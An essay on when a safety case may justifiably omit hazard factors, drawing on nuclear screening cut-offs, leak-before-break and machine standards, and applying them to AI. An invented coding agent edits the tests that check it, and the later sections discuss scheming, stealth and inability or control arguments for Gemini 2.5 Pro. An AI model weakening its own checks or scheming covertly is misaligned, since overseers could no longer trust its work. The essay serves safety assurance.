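# When a safety case may justifiably leave a hazard factor out of its argument

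## What a safety case is and the ways something can be missing from it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write them, and a few developers of advanced AI have recently started to. A safety case informs a decision, usually whether to build, license or release something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes the usual order: the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a safety case must explain why good test results show that the system is safe enough, not just report them.

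The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for the UK's nuclear inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts that give confidence in the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is relevant to the claim and why it is enough. The scope of the case is the system, uses, harms and period it covers.

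In an invented example, a payments company gives its engineers a coding agent, an AI system that reads the company's code, writes changes to it and runs tests with little supervision. The company wants to claim that over the next six months the agent will not cause an outage of the payment service lasting more than an hour. Three smaller claims support this one. The agent has no passwords for the live service. No change goes live until it has passed a set of automated tests and an engineer has approved it. If a bad change goes live, engineers can undo it within ten minutes.

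The company's evidence consists of its permission settings, the log of a timed drill in which engineers undid a change, and a trial in which staff planted 50 faulty changes and the tests and reviewers stopped 48. The trial result alone doesn't show that the planted faults resemble the ones the agent would really make, or that engineers would have spotted and undone the other two within the hour, so the argument must give a reason to think both are true. The scope is this version of the agent, used by the company's own engineers on the company's own code for six months, with long outages as the harm.

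### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to disasters. In 1957 one of the piles that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*).

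Chemical plants followed. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough, after a botched modification to the plant, killed 28 people, and a major chemical accident occurred at Seveso in Italy two years later. By 1984 British rules required manufacturers to write safety reports on their dangerous substances and the accidents these might cause. The offshore oil industry had no such requirement when 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The public inquiry endorsed safety cases, and in *Major Hazards Onshore and Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the UK's offshore safety regulator, reported on draft regulations to require them. A safety case requires an operator to consider what might go wrong at its own site. Under the older approach, which prescribed how to build and run things, an operator could comply without doing so.

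Researchers and developers began applying safety cases to general-purpose AI around 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which severe risks they assess and what they do about them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note this adoption but criticise its form. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from design to retirement, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release and so tend to leave out decisions about how to train it.

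Google DeepMind published one such case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rests on an inability argument, which is an argument that the system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months on an external review of the case, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Much of what they found concerned things that were missing or might have been, because they could not always tell from the text.

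### Why no case includes everything

Feakins and colleagues use the standard engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A risk pathway is a sequence of steps by which a system could come to cause harm. In the payments company, the hazard might be the agent's power to change payment code. In one pathway from that hazard, the agent writes a faulty rounding rule, the tests don't check rounding, a reviewer approves the change, and a service starts to reject payments. An input condition is a circumstance the system may meet in use, such as a kind of request, a tool it can reach or a setting it runs in. Examples for the coding agent include a request typed in a hurry on a Friday evening and a bug report pasted in from a customer. A factor is any risk pathway or input condition that a safety case could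 include or leave out.

There are too many factors for a safety case to include them all. If twenty conditions around the coding agent can each take one of two values, they form more than a million combinations, and a real workplace has far more than twenty conditions. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually for a system that the public can use for almost anything. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues say that a red team, a group that searches for ways to make the system do harm, will probably not find every strategy open to a determined user. In particular, it is unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the extra software that people add to a model to make it more capable.

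Trying to include everything can also obscure the serious hazards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of faults in safety cases from the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. One is giving trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, until nobody can see which matter. Wilkinson, himself a regulator, thought that few if any safety cases could count as complete.

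Under the same nuclear guide, a case should nevertheless be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". Completeness therefore depends on which omissions are acceptable for that purpose. A case for six months of internal coding, for example, need not cover everything that a case for public release would. However, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases are not meant to provide a comprehensive set of scenarios from hazard to harm. They want developers to build that set separately and feed it into the case.

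### Four ways to leave something out

The most open way to leave a factor out is to declare it out of scope. The payments company does this when it limits its case to its own engineers. If it later sells the agent to a bank, the case does not cover what happens there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also limits its scope. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released to outsiders. For models OpenAI uses internally, they apply only in some cases, to risks that come from getting around oversight.

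Declaring a limit is honest, but the risk beyond it remains and passes to someone else, who may not know about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this criticism of the Gemini case, which relied on oversight inside Google DeepMind that customers do not get with the model. It recommends a practice from railway engineering, where a component ships with written conditions of use under which its safety claim holds. A declared limit can also be so vague that a reader cannot tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. Barrett and colleagues could not work out whether "internal deployment" of Gemini meant some particular teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, nor whether the case covered harm from plain mistakes.

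An analyst screens out a factor by dropping it from detailed study because it meets a stated criterion. The harm is still in scope, and the company still promises that it will not happen. Suppose the payments company extends its case to leaks of customer data. The agent runs on machines with no connection to the outside internet, so the company drops the pathway in which the agent posts customer records to a public website, and records that reason. A reviewer can then challenge the reason, for example by asking whether the server from which the agent downloads software packages counts as an outside connection. If it does, the pathway needs detailed study. In other industries the criterion is often a number, such as a frequency below which analysts do not study a factor further.

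A factor can also be missing because a broader worst-case assumption stands in for it. A bad change could damage the company's database in dozens of ways, and the company studies none of them. It assumes instead that the whole database vanishes at once, and shows that engineers can restore it from a backup in forty minutes. This is a bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic estimate used to show that the true value cannot be larger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats bounding analyses as a way to deal with contributors to risk that a plant's numerical model leaves out. The method saves a great deal of labour when the bound is the worst case, but total loss may not be the worst case here. If a change corrupts a few records a day and nobody notices for a month, the backups will contain the corruption too, and the forty-minute estimate will no longer hold.

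Other factors are missing because nobody noticed them. The agent in the example can edit the files that contain the automated tests, because engineers often ask it to write tests. But the case treats the tests as an independent check on the agent, and no one at the company has connected the two facts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the usual causes of such gaps in nuclear cases, including a poor understanding of how people actually operate the plant and a superficial treatment of human behaviour. The document contains no sign of such an omission, so someone has to find it by analysing the system afresh. This is why Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own risk pathways and compare them with the developer's.

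A draft of NRC guidance distinguishes phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that people have identified but have no agreed method for handling. AI has many factors of the second kind. If a safety case silently omits one because there is no good way to measure it, the reader can't tell whether anyone had thought of it.

### An omission is a claim

The payments company's main claim is that the agent will not cause a long outage by any route within the claim's scope, including routes nobody has studied. If the company leaves a factor out of its argument, it is therefore asserting that the main claim holds whatever that factor does, and that assertion could be false.

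The evidence needed to justify leaving out a factor depends on how it went missing. Excluding it from scope requires evidence that the boundary will hold; Buhl and colleagues note that a developer may have to explain how it will prevent uses it has declared out of scope. Screening it out requires evidence that the stated reason is true and will stay true for as long as the case is in force. Covering it with a bound requires showing that nothing under the bound is worse than the bound itself. If nobody noticed the factor, there is no direct evidence about it, so the case has to rely on evidence about the search, including who searched, how they did it, and whether that kind of search tends to find such factors.

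In the Gemini case, much depended on an assertion like this. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could cause severe harm only if it was as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. The case could then leave out pathways that need no such skill. The argument rested partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two in software, neither of which involved anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

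Google DeepMind could fairly set these incidents aside as accidents only if its case was limited to deliberate misbehaviour, which the reviewers could not establish. Even then, the incidents would weaken the premise, because a system that meant to do harm could use the same unguarded route, and a coding agent has access to that kind of route.

### Factors alone and factors together

Suppose the payments company discovers that its agent can edit the tests. It reruns the trial with that ability switched on, finds that reviewers still catch nearly everything because they read each change line by line, and concludes that the factor hardly matters. The company has measured the factor's marginal influence, which is how much the risk changes with that factor when the others stay fixed or the analyst averages over them. It might separately measure what happens when busy reviewers skim, and find little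 damage because the untouched tests catch the faults. Although each result alone looks like a reason to drop a factor from the safety case, neither safeguard stops a bad change from reaching the live service when the agent has weakened a test and the reviewer skims because the tests passed. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more factors together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

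Engineers have long known about such effects. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors about cases that treat an earthquake and a tsunami as separate hazards when one may cause the other. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, identifies seven factors that combined over three decades to destroy the aircraft and kill the 14 servicemen aboard. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developer assesses each part of the system by itself, then assesses interactions in a separate step.

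Specialists disagree about how to treat omissions, and five views stand out. Analysts who quantify nuclear risk hold that a safety case may omit a factor if they can show that its contribution to the risk is small enough. A stricter view is that a low estimated probability is never sufficient by itself and that only demonstrated impossibility justifies an omission. The Office for Nuclear Regulation shares the first part of that view for accidents with a large or early release of radioactivity. It holds that meeting a probability target does not by itself show that a plant has practically eliminated such accidents, and that the case must also substantiate the equipment and human actions it relies on. Assurance theorists, who study what makes a safety argument sound, would have the author record every omission as a doubt that somebody must resolve or knowingly accept. AI developers mostly confine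 their attention to risks that are severe, new and measurable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, starts from the belief that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. Systems safety researchers distrust judging factors one at a time, because they think accidents come from combinations of factors.

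## The view that a small enough contribution may be left out

Analysts who quantify nuclear risk routinely leave hazards out of their models, and they justify this by calculating how little those hazards could add to the risk. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, a model made up of accident scenarios, each with an estimated frequency and consequence. Modelling falling satellites takes time that specialists could spend on fires. If a bounding estimate shows that a hazard adds at most a hundredth of the risk that the regulator tolerates, the analyst can stop there, because a more careful study could only lower that figure and would not change the decision about the plant.

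The argument holds even if the hazard is real and the estimate of its contribution is fifty times too high, as long as the estimate is not too low.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of six countries and several international bodies, offers a consistency argument for leaving out very rare events. Plant models omit wars and pandemics, although history suggests that these return every few decades or centuries. A model that omits them but includes an event expected once in ten million years gives a distorted picture of what threatens the plant. The same comparison could equally support adding wars to the model.

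### From 68 hazards to a handful

External hazards, such as floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes, come from outside a plant. They deserve care because a single one can disable several safeguards at once. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes how analysts decide which to study.

The analyst starts with a list of hazards, which should be exhaustive. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, compiled a list of 68 from the literature. Analysts can group related entries, so that tornadoes, hurricanes and the debris they throw become one high-wind hazard. A long list helps when the main threat is unusual. At Loviisa in Finland, a blocked cooling water intake was the largest contributor to the risk from severe weather.

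Qualitative criteria need few or no numbers. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lets an analyst drop a hazard that cannot happen close enough to the plant to affect it, such as a tsunami at a plant far inland. The analyst can also drop a hazard that develops so slowly that staff will have the time and means to deal with it, or one already covered by the definition of another hazard. Recent US applications do not rely on that last reason alone.

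Two further criteria compare one hazard with another. A safety case can leave out a hazard if, even at its most severe, it is milder than another hazard the plant can already withstand and would strain the same equipment in the same way. It can also leave out a hazard that is much rarer than one the plant's design allows for and could have no worse consequences. A Canadian standard gives the example of high but steady air pressure, which an assessment of the pressure changes in a tornado may already cover.

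Whatever remains goes to quantitative criteria. Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018), in *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, used the same two kinds of criteria for the Belgian sites at Tihange and Doel. The usual calculation is a product:

frequency of core damage from the hazard = frequency of the hazard × probability of core damage if the hazard occurs

Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. The conditional core damage probability is the chance that a hazard will cause core damage if it occurs. Under the US standard, an analyst can drop a hazard if a demonstrably conservative analysis puts the hazard's frequency multiplied by this probability below one in a million per year. The analyst can instead show that the version of the hazard the plant's designers planned for occurs less than once in 100,000 years and would then damage the core less than one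 time in ten, which also puts the product below one in a million per year.

The US standard requires analysts to walk round the plant and its surroundings to confirm the reason for each exclusion, because a new pipeline next door, for example, would invalidate an argument that pipelines are too far away to matter.

### Cut-offs that differ a thousandfold

The numbers vary widely between the countries and bodies that the Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed.

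| Where | What the analyst estimates for the hazard | Cut-off per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Core damage | 1 in 1 million |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | Fuel damage | 1 in 10 million |
| Canada, existing reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage | 1 in 1 billion |

The US cut-off is a thousand times looser than the Swiss one for the same outcome. The Canadian figure is harder to compare because it applies to large releases, which are rarer and worse than core damage. Finland requires a risk assessment of external hazards but prescribes no screening method. Germany uses few screening criteria and instead prescribes how to treat each hazard. For aircraft, for example, German designers must assume the crash of a Phantom fighter jet.

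Many of the documents that set these cut-offs give no reason for them. Most also don't say whether the cut-off applies to the median estimate, the mean or an upper bound, which can differ greatly when a frequency is uncertain. The survey cites an estimate for small losses of reactor coolant that ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand per year. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the most common choice in such models, the median is about 3 in 100,000 and the mean is about nine times higher. A hazard with that much uncertainty could be left out if the cut-off applies to the median but not if it applies to the mean.

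Hazards are harder to leave out of the safety case for a very safe new reactor. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards*, trace the US cut-off to a total core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the highest at which operators may still make voluntary use of risk arguments. The cut-off is 1% of that total, or one in a million per year. But under NRC guidance, analysts should also adjust the cut-off to the plant's own baseline risk. For a new reactor with a core damage frequency of about one in a million per year, it falls to about one in 100 million. Meteorites are as likely to hit a new reactor as an old one, so hazards that older plants dismissed quickly now need detailed study.

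Solar flares, which can knock out the power grid, are one example. Fiely and colleagues multiply the frequency of a flare stronger than that of March 1989, about 2 in 100 per year, by a one-in-a-million chance that the loss of grid power would damage the core. For flares larger than any on record, they use a standard formula for events that nobody has yet observed, dividing half an event by the years of observation. With 400 years of sunspot records, this gives one in 800 per year, which they multiply by the same small chance. The two results add up to about 2 in 100 million per year, which is twice the new cut-off and about a fiftieth of the old one.

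The meteorite estimate divides impacts into 17 size classes and multiplies the frequency of each class by the share of the Earth's surface on which an impact could wreck the plant. The total is more than six times the new cut-off, though still far below the old one.

Fiely and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, and they want the rules relaxed. One of their proposals is to ignore events that would devastate a continent or the planet anyway, which is hard to dispute for a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across. Another is to compare each hazard with the plant's risk from all causes, including fires and earthquakes, not just the risk from failures inside the plant. That would put the cut-off for Westinghouse's AP1000 design at about 2 in 100 million.

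Whether the sliding cut-off is a mistake depends on its purpose. A fixed limit makes sense if the aim is to protect the public, and the designers of a safer plant may then fairly leave out hazards that make up a larger share of its total. But if the aim is to keep the model a fair picture of what could damage this particular plant, a hazard worth about 3% of the total, as meteorites are for the AP1000 on these rough figures, belongs in the model however small the total is. One drawback of the sliding cut-off, as the Nuclear Energy Agency points out, is that an identical hazard may be included in one plant's model and left out of another's.

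### Written reasons at waste repositories

Analysts of underground waste repositories have to look 10,000 years ahead, so they have no operating record to rely on. For Yucca Mountain, the planned repository in Nevada, US regulations require them to document a technical basis for including or excluding a specific feature, event or process, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules. They must study an item in detail if leaving it out would significantly change the size or timing of people's radiation doses or of releases from the site.

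The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) excludes anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring, or one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of performance assessments* (2006) uses the 10,000-year form of this limit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. The applicant there must first identify everything that might affect the site, including sequences and combinations of events, and then document why it left any of them out.

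The U.S. Department of Energy's *Scope of Performance Assessments* (2009) describes how this worked in New Mexico. The department began with more than 1,200 candidate factors from repository programmes around the world, narrowed them to 237, and then screened out 154. It excluded some, such as deliberate drilling into the waste, because the regulations exclude them. Glaciation, new geological faults and large meteorites fell below the probability limit, and others would not have changed the predicted releases significantly. The department also left out some beneficial processes, such as the build-up of contaminants in soil, because omitting them makes the prediction more pessimistic. The EPA (1998), the US environmental regulator, evaluated every item, focusing on those the department had left out.

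Since each omission had a written reason, the department could test that reason later. When it reviewed the list for recertification in 2004, it changed 7 of the 237 decisions and updated the description or argument for another 120.

### Sixty omissions at one per cent each

Omissions that are small individually can add up to a large risk. With a cut-off at 1% of the tolerated risk, sixty omitted pathways could together account for up to 60% of it, though no single decision would look wrong. The total could be similar under the US nuclear figures. If all 68 hazards on EPRI's list were just under one in a million per year, together they would make up about two thirds of the one-in-10,000 figure on which the cut-off is based.

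At a real plant the sum is likely to be far smaller, because many hazards are excluded on qualitative grounds and contribute almost nothing, and the bounds on the rest are pessimistic. But this depends on the plant, and the US criteria, as the Nuclear Energy Agency lists them, test one hazard at a time, so someone still has to add up the bounds to show that the sum is small.

If an analyst omits *n* hazards, each known to contribute less than a cut-off *c*, their total contribution is less than *n* × *c*. This holds even if the hazards are connected, provided each estimate includes the accidents in which that hazard combines with others.

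An analyst can also make a hazard look small by dividing it into parts. In Fiely and colleagues' calculation, 16 of the 17 classes of meteorite each fall below the new cut-off, but together those 16 total more than three times the cut-off. The EPA's general rule on waste disposal offers some protection because, in CustomsMobile's copy, the cut-off applies to "categories of events or processes" and not to single events, though someone still has to decide how broad a category should be.

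### Making the unimportant parts worse together

US regulators require a test of the combined effect for plant equipment. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), known as 10 CFR 50.69, allows operators to sort equipment by its importance to risk. Safety equipment found to matter little no longer needs all the special testing, documentation and quality assurance that nuclear rules otherwise require.

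The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), written by the US industry's trade association, sets out the method. It measures a component's importance in two ways. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the plant's risk that comes from accidents in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were certain to fail. A very reliable valve can score low on the first measure, because it seldom fails, and high on the second, because the plant depends on it.

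A component is a candidate for the significant group if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 (half a per cent of the risk) or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. For a shared cause that disables several components at once, the risk achievement worth threshold is 20.

The guideline applies the first threshold to the combined contribution of all the ways a component can fail. In its worked example, the model includes six for a valve, including a failure to open and closure for maintenance. Each is below the threshold of 0.005, but together they come to 0.0108, so the valve counts as significant.

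That accounts for many small contributions from one component, but not for the combined effect of many low-ranked components. So after the ranking, analysts multiply the unreliability of all the low-ranked components in the model at the same time. The guideline suggests a factor of 3 to 5. The analysts then recalculate the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity. If the increase is above the NRC's limits, the operator may have to lower the Fussell-Vesely threshold, for instance to 0.0025, and rank everything again.

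The joint test can reveal problems that the ranking does not show. If an accident requires two low-ranked components to fail independently, tripling the unreliability of both makes the accident nine times as frequent. Fussell-Vesely importance counts accidents that involve several components, but only at the failure rates already in the model.

The NRC's advisory committee found the justification for a multiplier of five in an earlier draft weak and asked for a better one, according to an NRC transcript. The 2005 guideline gives two considerations for choosing the multiplier. The resulting risk must stay within the NRC's limits, and monitoring must be able to detect a deterioration of that size. The first consideration looks circular, since it seems to let an operator pick a multiplier that passes. It makes more sense if the multiplier is a ceiling on how far the equipment may deteriorate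 before somebody acts, in which case the reassurance comes as much from the monitoring as from the calculation.

A more serious limitation for safety cases is that the test works only on what is in the model. Analysts can triple the failure rate of a low-ranked valve, but they have no rate to triple for a hazard they screened out. To run the same test on omissions, whoever writes the safety case would have to keep a rough entry for each one, with its bound, and raise them all together. The guideline does cover one related case. If analysts left a component out of an earthquake model because it was so sturdy, the operator must keep it that sturdy, whatever its ranking.

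NRC staff have also questioned whether a small product of frequency and consequence is enough when the consequence is severe. EPRI had proposed a new way of ranking pipes and similar components under the same rule. The staff objected that a pipe rupture expected once in 100 million years could rank as unimportant even if it was certain to damage the core. Earlier rankings of such components were based on consequence alone, and anything above a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage counted as serious. The staff also noted that operators could repair low-ranked pipes with materials whose failure probability is unknown, so a pipe ranked low because ruptures were expected to be rare could become more likely to rupture.

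EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) replies that a severe consequence is not the same as a high risk. The revised proposal nevertheless concedes that a pipe counts as significant if its rupture would have more than a one in a hundred chance of damaging the core, however rare the rupture is.

### What the numbers depend on

Quantitative screening needs at least a bounding estimate of how often a hazard occurs and how likely it then is to cause damage, according to EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization*. The results hold only for the plant's current design and surroundings. Most of what this kind of screening needs is missing for advanced AI.

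The most obvious gap is data on how often failures happen. By 2005 the world's reactors had run for more than 10,000 reactor-years, which gave analysts a long record of equipment failures. The payments company has six months of experience with its coding agent. If the agent causes no long outage in that time, the formula that Fiely and colleagues used for unseen solar flares, half an event divided by the period of observation, gives an estimate of one long outage per year. The company would need 500,000 years without a long outage to bring that estimate down to one in a million per year.

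The company does better if it counts tasks. After a million tasks without an outage, the same formula gives an outage probability of one in two million per task. That estimate holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, and a new tool or group of users can suddenly make them different. The company may soon have good statistics on ordinary coding mistakes. But a long run of uneventful tasks is weak evidence about an agent that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to do something else.

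A reactor's design is also fairly stable, and its operator has to evaluate changes before making them. The company may replace the model behind its agent within the six months, and would then need to argue that the old failure counts still apply. Redundancy is also harder to achieve with an agent. A second pump helps because it will probably work when the first one fails, but two copies of an agent share the same model, so a request that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

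The third gap is the lack of a tested model of how failures lead to harm. Engineers can trace the path from a broken valve to a damaged core through equipment whose behaviour they understand. For the agent, the model would need to give the probability that a bad change gets past the automated tests and the reviewer. In the company's trial, 2 of the 50 planted faults got through, and a standard calculation puts the true rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. But that rate is for planted faults, and nobody has a validated model of how it changes when the agent weakens a test and the reviewer skims.

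The qualitative criteria are easier to apply to AI agents because they don't depend on these numbers. An agent without a password to a database cannot delete it, much as a tsunami cannot reach a plant far inland. But an engineer can give the agent a password in a few seconds, whereas the plant will stay inland.

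## The view that only a demonstrated impossibility may be left out

Some engineers would not leave a catastrophic failure out of a safety case just because someone has calculated that it is rare. There is too little experience of the worst accidents to check the calculation, so it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing. They want a reason why the failure cannot happen, such as a law of physics, a feature of the design, or unusually strong evidence about materials and workmanship. NRC staff took a similar position when they objected to EPRI's pipe rankings.

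Few hazard factors are strictly impossible. Even the strictest established practices sometimes allow a safety case to leave out failures that are only very unlikely, but they require different evidence than a frequency cut-off does.

### Faults a machine designer may ignore

When someone opens the guard on an industrial press, a switch on the guard should cut the power. ISO 13849, the international standard for the parts of machine control systems that protect people, requires the designer to consider how the switch and its wiring could fail. For example, a wire might short, or the lever that works the switch might snap. Nobody could build a machine that stays safe under every conceivable fault, so the standard permits fault exclusion, in which the designer assumes that a particular fault will not occur.

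A designer may exclude a fault because it is technically improbable, because general engineering experience gives reason not to expect it, or because the technical requirements of the application deal with it. The designer must put a detailed justification in the machine's technical file. The second part of the standard lists common faults and the conditions for excluding them. For example, a short circuit between two wires could make the control system register an open guard as closed. The designer may exclude this fault if the wires run in separate cables, or if they are permanently fixed and protected from outside damage. An inspector can check either condition by looking at the machine, without knowing a failure rate.

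Exclusions become harder to justify as the stakes rise. ISO 13849 grades safety functions from a to e, and a function at grade e must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. Under the 2012 validation rules, a designer working at that grade cannot assume that the lever of a guard switch will never break, so the machine needs a second switch.

### Accidents a nuclear plant must rule out

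The International Atomic Energy Agency requires the "practical elimination" of nuclear accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. A designer can achieve this either by making the accident physically impossible or by showing, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

In some boiling-water reactors, a physical argument rules out a hydrogen explosion in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. In a severe accident, the metal around the overheated fuel reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen. Operators keep the containment full of nitrogen, and without oxygen the hydrogen cannot burn, however much of it there is. This argument is correct, but it applies only inside the containment. The damaged reactors at Fukushima had nitrogen in their containments in 2011, and the hydrogen did not explode there, but it leaked into the surrounding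 buildings, which were full of air, and exploded.

No law of physics prevents the steel vessel that holds the reactor core from bursting, so designers have to show with high confidence that a burst is extremely unlikely. They do this with tough steel, tight control of forging and welding, regular inspections and limits on how fast operators may heat or cool the vessel. A low calculated frequency cannot replace these measures, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes the same view. An analyst whose best estimate is one burst in 100 million years, but who could easily be wrong by a factor of ten thousand, has not met the requirement for high confidence.

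### Pipes that leak before they break

The main cooling pipes of a pressurised-water reactor carry water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If one snapped, its broken ends would whip about and a jet of water and steam would hit nearby equipment. US designers once had to assume such a break and fit heavy restraints and shields around the pipes. These got in the way of inspectors, who therefore spent longer exposed to radiation.

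The NRC relaxed the rule in 1986 and 1987. A designer may now exclude these dynamic effects if analyses that the NRC has approved show that the probability of a rupture is extremely low. The reasoning, called leak-before-break, is that a crack in a tough pipe will go through the wall and leak long before it is big enough to break the pipe, so operators will notice the leak and shut the reactor down.

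The legal test is a probability, but analysts usually show that a pipe meets it with a calculation about one crack. They assume that a crack already goes right through the wall and leaks at ten times the lowest rate the plant's instruments can detect (ten gallons a minute if they can detect one). They then calculate how long a crack would have to be to break the pipe under heavy loads, including an earthquake. This length must be at least twice the length of the assumed crack. The exclusion is narrow, because designers must still provide emergency cooling and a containment that can cope with a complete break.

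A pipe qualifies only if it is unlikely to be damaged in a way the calculation does not cover. The NRC's review criteria exclude pipes prone to stress corrosion, in which a corrosive environment slowly cracks metal under tension. Such a crack can spread a long way around a pipe before it gets through the wall at any point.

Many approved pipes had welds made of nickel alloys that engineers had considered resistant to stress corrosion. In October 2000, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found boric acid deposits near the weld that joins a main cooling pipe to the reactor vessel. Stress corrosion had cracked right through the weld, and the leak was too small for the plant's monitoring to detect. In 2006, inspectors at Wolf Creek in Kansas found signs of cracks running around the circumference of similar welds. Cracks in this direction are more dangerous because they can sever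 the pipe.

The NRC did not cancel all the approvals. Operators inspected the welds more often and reinforced many of them. The NRC and EPRI also built a computer model of rupture that includes stress corrosion, and its results have supported leak-before-break for the pipes they studied. The original calculations were not wrong about the cracks they assumed, but the approvals had depended on the absence of a cracking mechanism. They now depend on inspection, repair and a probability estimate.

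### Inability arguments

The closest equivalent for an AI system is the inability argument, which has two premises:

1. The system cannot cause the harm without a certain capability.
2. The system lacks that capability.

If a harm requires a capability that the system lacks, the system cannot cause that harm, and the safety case can leave out every pathway that needs the capability. Suppose a payments company worries that its coding agent might sneak a damaging change past the reviewers. The company could argue that this takes skill at disguising code and that the agent lacks this skill. It would then not have to list all the places where the agent might hide a change. Unlike hazard-by-hazard estimates, the argument also covers pathways that nobody has thought of.

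Both premises have to be very general. The first covers every route to the harm, so a single counterexample refutes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that blocking one essential step in a pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but an analyst must examine the alternative routes before drawing a conclusion about the overall risk. The second premise is that something is absent, and most of the evidence for it comes from tests that the system failed.

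Moderate doubts about the premises matter a great deal when the target is strict. If the company has a 5% doubt about each of the two premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. The chance of harm could be lower, because the agent might do nothing harmful even if the argument fails. But Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of an inability case, set the target at less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. With a 10% chance that the argument fails, the case would meet this target only if the chance of such an event after a failure were below one in a million per year. The company would need a different argument to show that.

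Clymer and colleagues set out the evidence an inability argument normally needs. A red team first works out how users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test than the real harm and that any system capable of causing the harm could do. The developer trains the system on examples of success at these tasks and checks that it still fails. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users and the system itself.

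They define an inability argument as one that must hold in any realistic setting, even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. They call an argument a control argument if it relies on restrictions or monitoring for safety. For example, an agent that cannot delete a database because it has no password is under control, whereas inability would mean that it could not work out how to delete the database even with the password.

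### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case is about scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. Its first premise is that a model needs two capabilities to cause severe harm this way: the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to find out and use relevant facts about itself and the setting it runs in. Its second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities, which Google DeepMind supported with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

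It is not entirely clear how strong a conclusion Google DeepMind meant to draw. The main claim in its diagram of the argument is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, which means that such harm is impossible. But the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it, which means only that such harm is very unlikely.

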